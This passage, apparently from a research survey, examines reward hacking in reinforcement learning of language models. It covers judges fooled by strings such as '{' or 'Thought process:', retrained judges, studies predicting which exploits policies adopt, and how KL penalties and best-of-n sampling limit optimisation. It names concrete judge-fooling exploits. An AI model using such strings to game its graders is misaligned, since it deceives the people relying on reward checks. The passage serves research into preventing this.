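The distinction matters for Hibbard's argument that a machine able to tell a smiley from a human face would not reward the smiley. A judge that can grade Olympiad solutions can surely tell a solution from a colon, but its reward depends on the verdict it writes, and in these experiments the verdict often didn't reflect that ability.

### Retraining the judge

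An error from not reading the response properly might be easier to correct than a distorted category, and the first attempts went well. Zhao and colleagues started with the 160,000 graded responses that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM. They added 20,000 examples, each made by keeping only the first sentence of a step-by-step solution and labelling it NO. The added examples included none of the ten test responses. They used the combined data to train two judges called Master-RMs, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

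The smaller judge's false-positive rate averaged 0.1% and peaked at 2.9%, while the larger judge's averaged 0.8% and peaked at 5.4%. Their agreement with people was 0.90 and 0.87 respectively, so they had not simply learned to output NO more often. Training on solutions cut off after one sentence also taught them to reject punctuation, which suggests they learned something more general than a list of banned phrases.

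The extra examples explain only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, built on the same 7-billion-parameter model but trained without them, already had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Most of the improvement came with ordinary training in grading, although the specialised judges also used a different prompt. Qwen2.5-72B supplied the labels for this training. It accepts two-thirds of empty answers, but its verdicts on real attempts were evidently good enough to train judges more robust than itself.

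Li and colleagues later tested the smaller Master-RM with their much larger collection of strings. On 2% to 10% of questions, at least one string fooled it, but none did when added to a wrong solution. They also trained Qwen3-30B to reject strings they had found. The rate at which strings from other model families fooled it fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, but a new search of other models found strings that together fooled it on about 10% of questions.

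They then used Qwen3-30B to reward a half-billion-parameter policy, without showing the policy any of the strings. With the original judge, five of ten runs on the high-school problems produced at least 200 wrongly rewarded responses out of 8,000, most of them empty. With the retrained judge, none of the ten runs reached 200, although the policy's responses still became very short in two of them.

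Omni-Judge was harder to repair. When it was trained on strings sampled in proportion to how common each kind was, its rate on unfamiliar strings ended at 32%, slightly above where it began. Giving nine kinds of string equal weight reduced the rate to 10%. Li and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quantity. In their clearest comparison, ten strings chosen to cover all nine kinds reduced the rate to 4%, while the ten most widely effective strings raised it to 98%. But fifty strings chosen for variety raised it to 99.9%, because two kinds supplied most of the added strings. Each of these results comes from a single training run. A developer who repeated the procedure with a slightly different mixture could end up with a judge that is easier to fool than the original.

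## Why do policies find some flaws and miss others?

A judge may accept hundreds of worthless strings, but a policy trained against it usually settles on one or two of them, or on none. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw both outcomes in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, using two closely related judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. Fixed rules checked each answer, and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge rechecked the answers the rules rejected. The judge was an ordinary DeepSeek model in one run and, in another, the same model after further training in grading had made it more accurate.

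After about 450 steps, the policy began to exploit the retrained judge with a single character, such as "{", or with long stretches of meaningless text. Its rewards rose sharply, while the share of its answers that GPT-4o marked correct eventually fell steeply. Nobody had planted these exploits, so ordinary training can reach gibberish. The policy never exploited the original judge, even though in separate tests that judge accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols and 20.8% of gibberish answers. The retrained judge accepted 29.5% and 10.6%, respectively.

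Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original judge. Another possibility is that the policies rarely wrote the strings this judge accepted.

### An exploit has to appear before training can reinforce it

This experiment and the main one below both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, often eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability. If every response in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

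A policy can't be rewarded for a response it never produces. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a task that the starting policy never solved. None earned a single reward, even though the researchers trained two of them about five times as long. When the starting policy already succeeded about 20% of the time, all four methods worked.

The same applies to exploits, because the algorithm can't distinguish deserved rewards from undeserved ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with yes-or-no rewards makes rewarded responses more common than they were in the reference policy. According to *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025), a token's expected positive reinforcement is proportional to its current probability, so the effect is self-reinforcing.

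*The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out that a language model normally gives every finite string some probability, so a policy could in principle find any string, but in practice it finds only those likely enough to appear among the responses drawn.

### Propensity times false-positive rate

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) turned this into a prediction. It defines an exploit's propensity as how often the starting policy produces it unprompted, and its false-positive rate as how often the judge accepts it as correct. The product of the two is the exploit's exposure. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in each training step gives the number of rewards the exploit should earn per step at the start of training.

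One policy claimed to have analysed the problem and found the answer correct, without giving an answer, in 2.13% of its responses. The judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems, so with 256 responses per step, the expected number of rewards was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3 per step. The judge accepted another empty claim, that certain theorems proved the answer correct, on 90% of problems. But the policy made that claim in only 0.59% of responses, for an expected 1.4 rewards per step, and it exploited the first claim instead.

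To test the idea more widely, Lyu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 14 families of exploit that earlier researchers had found. These included lone symbols, random characters, fake system notices, claims of correctness and openers such as "Thought process:". The policy hardly ever wrote any of these, so the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. They made three starting policies this way, and each family made up 0.3% of the examples for one, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. A family's propensity therefore didn't depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

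The 36 main runs used seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, the three starting policies and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine runs tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three used policies without planted exploits. Each run lasted 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. An exploit counted as taking hold when the share of test outputs that used it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

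Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 runs. Lyu and colleagues then ran ten more, recording their predictions in advance. Six started from policies with only two planted exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that the exploit with the higher exposure was weaker on either propensity or false-positive rate. In the other four runs, they masked one exploit by automatically rejecting it, as a developer might after discovering it. The table shows how often the exploit that ranked highest on each measure was the first to take hold.

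| Measure | Main runs | Two-exploit runs | Masked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first exploit had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. The 12 runs started from only three policies, so they aren't fully independent, but each two-exploit run had its own starting policy.

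False-positive rates are more useful for predicting whether an exploit will take hold at all. Across the 24 runs with the first four judges, an exploit that took hold had a higher false-positive rate than one that did not in 93.7% of comparisons, and a higher exposure in 97.4%. Ranking judges by their accuracy on ordinary answers was worse than guessing at predicting which exploits would take hold.

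Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges from the earlier experiment. On hard problems, exploits took hold in all three runs with the retrained judge but in only one with the original. The retrained judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. This probably explains much of the earlier puzzle, because Huang and colleagues had averaged over many symbols, which hid a large difference on the one their policy used. The explanation is incomplete, though, because they didn't measure how often their policy wrote that symbol.

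### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

The starting policy solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. No exploit took hold on the easy problems, at exposures up to 9.4. In the main runs on the hard problems, exploits took hold at exposures as low as 1.92.

When a fraction *q* of the eight responses to a prompt earn a reward, the advantage of each rewarded response is

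√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

If an exploit is the only one of the eight responses in its group to earn a reward, its advantage is 2.47. If it is one of six that earn rewards, its advantage is 0.54. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard prompts and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard prompts.

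Rejected exploits have a negative advantage, so an exploit gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. An exploit with a false-positive rate of 61% is far above average on hard prompts but no better than average on easy ones, which leaves the policy little to gain from cheating on problems it can already solve. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, though, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

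The same comparison explains the one wrong prediction in the masked runs. The exploit with the highest exposure was a fake system notice, which the judge accepted on 30% of problems. But the judge already accepted 26% of the starting policy's outputs, so the notice had almost no advantage and never spread. The exploit ranked third by exposure took hold instead.

### One exploit can replace another

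Masking the first exploit to take hold in a main run delayed the next one by only 10 steps in one case and 20 in the other. Banning one phrase therefore does little to delay exploitation if the policy regularly writes others that the judge accepts.

Policies also switched exploits without any intervention. In one of the two-exploit runs, "{" took hold at step 40, and "Thought process:" followed at step 50 and later replaced it. The judge accepted "{" on 69% of problems and "Thought process:" on 86%. Early in the run, "{" appeared almost four times as often, so it was rewarded more often. Once "{" made up most of each group, the group's average reward rose towards 69%, and only an exploit that the judge accepted more often could become more common.

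Lyu and colleagues saw a later exploit become established in six runs, and each time it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. Exposure at the start of training doesn't predict these later changes. In another run with two exploits, the second had the higher false-positive rate but had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, so the first remained.

A policy therefore tends to start with the exploit that is easiest to reach. It may then move towards one that scores better, if it still samples that better exploit.

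### How rare is too rare?

Before Lyu and colleagues planted any exploits, 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses fell into one of the 14 families. At 256 responses per step, the policy would earn 0.028 rewards per step if the judge accepted every such response. In the main runs, a policy collected between 234 and 804 rewards for an exploit before the exploit took hold. At a constant 0.028 per step, that would take between 8,400 and 29,000 steps, which is a low estimate because it treats all 14 families as one exploit.

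But the rate needn't stay constant, since each reward makes the exploit more likely to appear again. If the rate doubled every 100 steps (an invented figure), the policy would collect 234 rewards in about 590 steps and 804 in about 765. Because the rate can grow like this, a short run without exploits is weak evidence that a longer one will have none.

Growth may also fail to start. At 0.028 rewards per step, the policy would wait an average of 36 steps for each of the first few rewards, and other updates could make the exploit rarer in the meantime. When Lyu and colleagues trained a policy without planted exploits against the retrained judge, only 5 of its 76,800 responses belonged to any of the exploit families, so none had begun to grow. In the runs where exploits took hold, policies had collected rewards at 1.2 to 3.4 times the initial rate up to that point. Every run used the same batch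 size, so the experiment can't show whether the number of rewards matters or their share of the batch.

Some policies are much more likely to produce exploits from the start. The policy that Huang and colleagues trained found its exploits without anyone planting them, as did the one that answered nearly everything with "Thought Process:". Fine-tuning data can also introduce an exploit by accident. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples, and the 1.2% (fewer than 200) that showed a model cheating on its task had a large effect on later reinforcement learning. Instructions also affect how quickly a policy learns exploits. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that Qwen models learned to exploit coding tasks very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits.

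An exploit can also become more common because it tends to appear in good responses. Wang and colleagues rewarded chosen habits, such as self-praise, and checked whether each habit occurred more often in good or bad responses early in training. The two habits most associated with bad responses took hold last, at steps 460 and 478. The three that were about equally common in both took hold between steps 68 and 116. Six runs are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, it favours mundane exploits, because ordinary training can spread a stock phrase along with the good answers that contain it. A lone "{" replaces the answer, so it can't spread this way.

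Measuring propensity takes relatively few samples when an exploit is fairly common. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 for each policy and set of problems, about 5% of the responses in one training run. Rarer exploits need another method. EleutherAI fine-tunes a copy of the policy on known exploits, uses the copy's reasoning to prompt the original policy, and then corrects for how unlikely the original policy was to produce that reasoning. Early in training, this method underestimates exploit rates by orders of magnitude.

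### False-positive rates of newer judges

Lyu and colleagues also audited two judges that Alibaba released in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B. They used one fixed string from each family on 471 problems.

| Judge | "{" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained DeepSeek judge, 1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| Original DeepSeek model, 1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 86% |
| xVerify-0.5B (specialised) | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |
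| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 0% | 1.5% |

Apart from these two strings, Qwen3.6 accepted only a fake system notice, on 0.6% of problems. Qwen3.8 accepted only the word "True", on 0.4%. The newer judges are much less likely to accept most of these strings. But an average over the 14 strings would make Qwen3.6 look fairly safe, even though it accepts "{" more often than any older judge in the table.

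If a policy wrote "{" in 0.3% of its responses, Qwen3.6 would reward "{" about 0.65 times per step. Lyu and colleagues predicted that this wouldn't be enough for an exploit to take hold in the policy that had received the smallest dose of "{", and none did. They calculated that Qwen3.8 would reward no exploit more than 0.17 times per step, so they didn't train a policy against it.

These rates apply to exact strings. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 8.3% of answers from the empty-symbol family, which includes "{". An audit of known strings can't measure the false-positive rate of a string nobody has tried.

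### Scores that reward partial progress

A yes-or-no judge gives no reward to a failed exploit, however close it came to working. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends a continuous score instead because the policy can learn from small differences. It also warns that a policy can game a continuous score unless the score measures the goal itself.

Suppose an exploit consists of ten unusual tokens, and the policy has an independent 1% chance of writing each one in the right place. The complete exploit appears once in 10^20 responses, so a policy that is rewarded only for the complete exploit will never find it. If the reward model instead adds one point for each token, the roughly 10% of responses that contain at least one of them score higher than the rest. Training makes those tokens more common, so more responses contain two or three, and the policy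 can eventually assemble an exploit it would never have sampled all at once.

Something like this must have happened in the gibberish search by Zhang and colleagues. GRPO compares each response only with others in its group, so the least bad gibberish had a positive advantage even when all of it scored badly. A yes-or-no reward for scores above 40 would presumably have given the policy nothing to learn from. But a much lower threshold might have worked, because about 1% of the first responses, or roughly six in each batch of 512, already beat GPT-5's answers.

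Rarity therefore offers less protection against the flaws of a scalar reward model. *Echo-N1* (2025) provides some direct evidence from training on empathetic conversation. It compared two rewards based on a scalar reward model's estimate of the probability that a response was better than a reference answer. One reward was the estimate itself, and the other was a discrete verdict derived from it. The policy took longer to start exploiting the reward model when it was trained with the discrete verdict. The paper attributes this to a clearer training signal, but the loss of partial credit would have the same effect.

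A yes-or-no judge can also reward gradual improvement. If it accepts one string on 30% of problems and a similar one on 60%, a policy can move from the first to the second, though it has to sample both. And a scalar score helps a policy reach an exploit only if the scores rise along the way. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) added a bonus to a reward model's score whenever a response contained the word "absolutely", and the policies ended up using it almost as often as possible. Apart from the bonus, adding one common word to a sensible answer barely lowers its score. Turning a sensible answer into gibberish probably means passing through broken text that scores worse than either. The gibberish search avoided this problem because its scrambled vocabulary made every response gibberish from the start.

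### Which bad optima does training reach?

For yes-or-no judges, whether real optimisation reaches bad optima, as claim (d) says, depends on how common an exploit is at the start. In the main runs, an exploit took hold only if it earned the starting policy a reward in at least about one in 130 responses. Some of the exploits that took hold were as alien as a lone "{". Others never spread, even though the judge accepted them more readily, because the policy wrote them too rarely. A policy can therefore exploit a flaw other than the judge's worst one, so a developer who tests only the judge may fix the wrong flaw.

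The threshold of one in 130 may not hold for other systems, because it comes from one small policy, short runs on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and 14 exploits that the researchers had planted. A larger policy might write exploits that nobody has catalogued, and a longer run could give rare ones time to become more frequent. The runs also had no KL penalty, which probably made exploitation easier.

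With scalar reward models, claim (d) depends more on whether scores rise steadily from sensible text to the exploit than on how often the policy writes the whole exploit. Scores evidently do rise this way for many mundane exploits. No published experiment has traced a path of steadily rising scores from sensible text to the gibberish that outscored GPT-5.

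## How far do KL penalties and best-of-n sampling let a policy move?

Before optimisation, a policy might produce a certain kind of nonsense once in a trillion responses. Whether this matters depends on how much more common optimisation can make it. Best-of-n sampling can make it at most n times more common. A KL penalty discourages increases but still allows enormous ones, because the KL divergence is an average over all the policy's responses.

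### The ceiling in best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling can make a response, or a kind of response, at most *n* times as likely, however inaccurately the reward model scores it. If the starting policy gives a response with probability *p*, the chance that it appears among the *n* draws is at most *np*, and it can't be selected unless it appears.

The KL divergence follows from a similar argument. Let *u* be the share of the starting policy's output that scores below a given response. That response wins if the other *n* − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability *u*^(*n*−1), and it could be any of the *n* draws. Its probability is therefore multiplied by *n* × *u*^(*n*−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses. For a winner, ln *u* averages −1/*n*, so

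KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The formula gives 1.8 nats for *n* = 16, 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 12.8 for *n* = 1,000,000. Its derivation assumes that every response is rare and that no two have the same score. Otherwise the true divergence is smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. For example, a policy that answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability can't move more than 0.69 nats, however large *n* is.

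The ceiling protects very well against any particular string of gibberish. The best 133-token string that Kwa and colleagues found had a probability of e^−1,340 under a Llama chat model, or about 10 nats per token. At that rate, a 2,048-token string has a probability of about one in 10^8,894. Taking the best of a million responses would raise that to at most one in 10^8,888.

The ceiling protects much less against exploits that the policy already writes fairly often. If 1% of its responses contain an exploit, 63% of batches of 100 will include at least one. The ceiling also applies to only one round of selection. If developers train the policy on the winners and repeat the process, the factors multiply. Ten rounds of best-of-16 could in principle make a type of response about a trillion times as likely, provided it turned up in the samples along the way.

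### The KL penalty as a price

With a KL penalty, training maximises the average of

*r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

where *r*(*y*) is the score of response *y*, π₀(*y*) is its probability under the starting policy and π(*y*) is its probability under the new one. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the β in the overoptimisation curves.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one response to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so adding probability must be worth the same for every response. Differentiating the objective, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does in its derivation, shows that this worth is *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant gives

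π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting policy as a prior and the exponential reward term as evidence. On this reading, the penalty never rules out a response that the starting policy could give, but a less likely response needs a higher score to become as probable as a more likely one.

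Under the formula, an answer needs β extra points of reward to offset each nat of improbability under the starting policy. Take a gibberish string that scores 26 points more than ordinary answers, roughly the gap between the optimised gibberish and GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based reward model. Suppose it has 2,048 tokens at 10 nats each, or 20,480 nats in all. Ordinary answers together make up nearly all of the starting policy's output, so as a group they have almost no improbability to offset. The gibberish becomes more likely than all of them combined only if 26/β is greater than 20,480, so β must be below about 0.0013.

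At β = 0.01, an advantage of 26 points would offset a KL divergence of 2,600 nats, enough for only 260 such tokens at 10 nats each. Short exploits incur a much smaller penalty. The policy that ended up answering almost every question with "Thought Process:" was trained with the same β. If it had originally given that answer once in a million responses (an invented figure), always giving it would add 13.8 nats, a penalty of 0.14 points. The judge accepted about 90% of such answers, so the switch would increase the reward after the penalty unless honest attempts averaged more than about 0.76 points.

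The formula gives the policy that perfect optimisation would reach. Real training can reinforce a response only after sampling it, so the KL penalty and the limits of sampling are separate protections, and either can work when the other fails.

### Cheaper gibberish

The figure of 20,480 nats is based on the assumptions that every token is equally surprising and that only one string is acceptable. Relaxing either assumption lowers the figure a lot.

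Language models readily continue a pattern, so repeated text quickly becomes predictable. Suppose the string is one 50-token fragment repeated to the end. The first copy adds 500 nats to the KL divergence. If the remaining tokens add 0.05 nats each, they contribute only another 100. At a total of 600 nats, the reward gain exceeds the KL penalty for any β below about 0.043, more than 30 times the earlier threshold.

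The number of successful strings matters because the KL divergence needed to produce them depends on their total probability under the starting policy, in other words its propensity to produce any of them. If each token in the original example could be any of 1,000 equally unlikely alternatives without changing the score, the KL divergence needed would fall by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, per token. The total would be about 6,300 nats instead of 20,480, which would raise the threshold to about 0.004.

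Nobody has published this total for the gibberish that outscored GPT-5, so we can't say what penalty would have kept a normal policy away from it.

### How much a small divergence allows

Suppose a policy gives a one-in-a-trillion kind of response 10% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is

0.1 × ln(0.1/10^−12) + 0.9 × ln 0.9 = 2.53 − 0.09 = 2.4 nats

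Best-of-30 sampling also has a divergence of 2.4 nats, but it can't produce the same kind of response more than 30 times in a trillion. The table gives the same comparison for other values of *n*.

| *n* | KL divergence | Highest rate under best-of-n | Highest rate for any policy with that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 nats | 16 in a trillion | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 1 in a billion | 23% |
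| 1,000,000 | 12.8 nats | 1 in a million | 49% |

A small KL divergence is therefore a much weaker guarantee than a small *n*. Gao and colleagues note that a tiny but well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget.

Whether a penalised policy would use its budget this way depends on the reward scores, and the switch can be abrupt. At β = 0.1, a type of response that initially had a one-in-a-trillion chance would make up 0.05% of the optimal policy's output if it scored 2 points more than the alternatives. Its share would rise to 7% with a 2.5-point advantage and 91% with a 3-point advantage. A modest change to the penalty or the reward model could therefore turn a policy that almost never produces exploits into one that produces little else.

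### When large errors are not rare enough

Kwa and colleagues studied what happens when the advantage has no upper limit. They treat the proxy score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function of *x*. A power law such as 1/*x*³ shrinks this slowly. Other distributions, such as the normal distribution, are light-tailed.

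They prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To construct such a policy, they make responses that score above a chosen threshold more common and leave everything else almost unchanged. The higher the threshold, the fewer of these responses the policy needs. In the table, each change raises the average score by about 10 points or more.

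| Threshold | Share of responses above it after the change | KL if the tail is 1/*x*³ | KL if the tail is e^−*x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the power law, a policy can achieve the same gain with almost no divergence by favouring rarer and more extreme responses. With the exponential tail, which counts as light, the divergence needed stays near 10 nats. If true quality is light-tailed, the policy optimised against the heavy-tailed reward ends up with an enormous score but an average quality no higher than the starting policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

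The policy very rarely gives a response that the reward model vastly overrates, and it behaves normally the rest of the time. This is milder than the name suggests and unlike the tiling in the smiley-face case. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think a fixed penalty would more likely drive up both the score and the divergence, in which case quality might rise too.

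They prove a more hopeful result for light tails. If the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Similar results hold for keeping only responses that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises, so the difference between heavy and light tails isn't specific to KL divergence.

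Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. Without it, optimisation can fail even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but adds a normal error with a variance of 4 to responses within one standard deviation of the average. Almost all the highest-scoring responses are then ordinary ones with large positive errors, so optimising harder can't take quality above the middling range.

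They measured the scores from two open reward models to see which case applies. A 1.4-billion-parameter model's scores for random strings were approximately normal. So were Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model that each began with five random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify, but one of the statistical tests was consistent with a light tail. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

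These samples can't show much about responses rarer than one in 16,000, which corresponds to 9.7 nats, and the gibberish in the earlier example would take thousands of nats to reach. The search for high-scoring strings found rarer responses than sampling could. A policy that gave the best of these strings 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the starting policy and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points, so almost any KL penalty would keep the policy away from the string. Zhang and colleagues later found much higher scores on other reward models, but they didn't report probabilities under a normal starting policy, so their results don't show whether a penalty would keep a policy from reaching those scores.

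These measurements seem to conflict with overoptimisation, since light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't make quality fall. Kwa and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, think the most likely explanation is that the errors tend to favour bad responses. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training against imperfect reward models works as well as it does.

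### A penalty that worked like stopping early

Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties of different strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy converge at a smaller KL divergence, but at any given divergence, penalised policies had no better gold scores than an unpenalised one. A developer could have achieved the same gold score by stopping an unpenalised run early.

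The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but not the gold score. This widened the gap between the two, so Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

Their algorithm also limits how far each update can move the policy from its own recent version, which indirectly slows its drift away from the starting policy. This limit seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why.

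The KL penalty is still valuable if it stops the policy before quality starts to fall, especially when developers have no gold score they can use to decide when to stop. But the penalty has to be the right strength, and in these experiments it didn't steer the policy towards better responses.

### Staying close to an imitator

How well a KL penalty works depends on the policy it keeps the model close to. That policy is usually a language model trained to predict human text, and its predictions differ from what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins its argument with a simple case. Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them can't rule it out and gives it a small probability. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it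 sometimes takes an action they never take.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that gives weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on simpler ones. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that people will maximise the reward. Past data can't be used to distinguish the two. If the variant takes only 20 more bits to describe, the imitator must give it at least about a millionth of the original's weight. A policy that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore has a total KL penalty of at most about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before run out slowly.

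Real language models aren't ideal imitators, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. A policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and unmodified Mixtral played the student. The reward was a small classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The researchers built a hard limit into the policy that capped its total divergence from Mixtral over each 256-token conversation at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

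With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which added divergence only once and made room for more replies. With a budget of 10 nats, it could establish the silence only part of the time.

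In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silent turns were at least as frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower. This is direct evidence that repeating a behaviour adds little KL divergence. A low divergence per token can therefore be misleading in a long response.

GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the unmodified model to the 10-nat policy 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy 89% of the time. Yet the summarisation policies that people liked had moved 14 and 18 nats from their starting policies. A similar divergence can evidently produce better summaries when the reward model is trained on human preferences, and an absurd lesson when the reward is a sentiment score. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody would choose student sentiment as a serious measure of teaching, but it shows that no fixed number of nats is safe for every reward.

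Cohen and colleagues tried an ordinary per-token penalty before they adopted the hard limit. A weak penalty no longer restrained the policy once it found a high-scoring strategy, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. This is as one would expect, given the abrupt switch in the optimal policy.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about human behaviour that remains reasonably likely and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. They prove that a policy that stays close to this imitator also stays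 close to the people it imitates, provided the imitator keeps the correct hypothesis. But nobody knows how to build a practical version, so they couldn't test it.

### Limiting the largest changes

Other proposals limit how much more likely individual responses can become. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) lists the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, among the older ones. A quantilizer ranks everything the starting policy might do by score and picks at random from a top share, such as the best 1%, instead of taking the very best. Everything in that top 1% becomes 100 times as likely, so the quantilizer does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the starting policy, however wrong the scores are. Best-of-100 sampling has the same limit. Neither method helps if the starting policy is dangerous, since a disaster that it causes once in 1,000 attempts could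 become a 10% risk.

The ceiling on best-of-n also limits the damage from reward-model errors. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a reward model by its average squared error on the starting policy's responses. Because best-of-n makes no response more than *n* times as likely, the average squared error on the responses it selects is at most *n* times as large, and the typical error is at most √*n* times as large. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the typical error starts at 0.01, it can rise to at most 0.04 for best-of-16 and 0.32 for best-of-1,000.

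They prove that the quality of the selected responses can actually fall short by about this much, so a larger *n* is not always better. A small *n* may miss good responses, while a large one makes it more likely that a response is selected because the reward model overrates it. Under realistic conditions, even the best choice of *n* can do worse than the theoretical optimum. They also note that a KL penalty can fail to reach this optimum whatever its strength.

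Their alternative uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's responses, of how many times more likely each has become, minus 1. For the policy that gives a one-in-a-trillion kind of response 10% of the time, the chi-squared divergence is about 10 billion, while the KL divergence is only 2.4 nats because it averages the logarithms of these increases. Under a chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy multiplies a response's original probability by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, rather than by one that grows exponentially with the score.

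Huang, Block and colleagues turned this into a sampling method. It draws many responses, estimates the cut-off and then accepts a response with a probability that depends on how far its score exceeds the cut-off. Beyond a certain point, drawing more responses no longer makes the method favour high-scoring responses more strongly. They compared the method with best-of-8,192 on three sets of test questions, using four reward models and a small language model from Microsoft.

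With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 made answers to grade-school mathematics problems about 6% less accurate than the starting policy's, while the new method made them about 1% more accurate. The new method did better in eight of the 12 combinations, but many of the differences weren't statistically significant. Best-of-8,192 improved on the starting policy in all nine combinations that used the three larger reward models. Under the theory, the difference should be small on questions like these, where an answer is either right or wrong.

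Laidlaw and colleagues derived a guarantee for the chi-squared penalty. Let *r* be the correlation between score and quality among the starting policy's responses, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

gain in quality ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − *r*²) × chi-squared)) / *r*

Suppose *r*, the correlation between score and quality, is 0.8 and scores follow a normal distribution. Best-of-4 sampling raises the average score by 1.03 standard deviations and has a chi-squared divergence of 1.29, so average quality must rise by at least 0.44 standard deviations. The guaranteed gain falls to 0.19 for best-of-16 and disappears by best-of-64. Quality may still rise at that point, but a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary responses no longer guarantees it.

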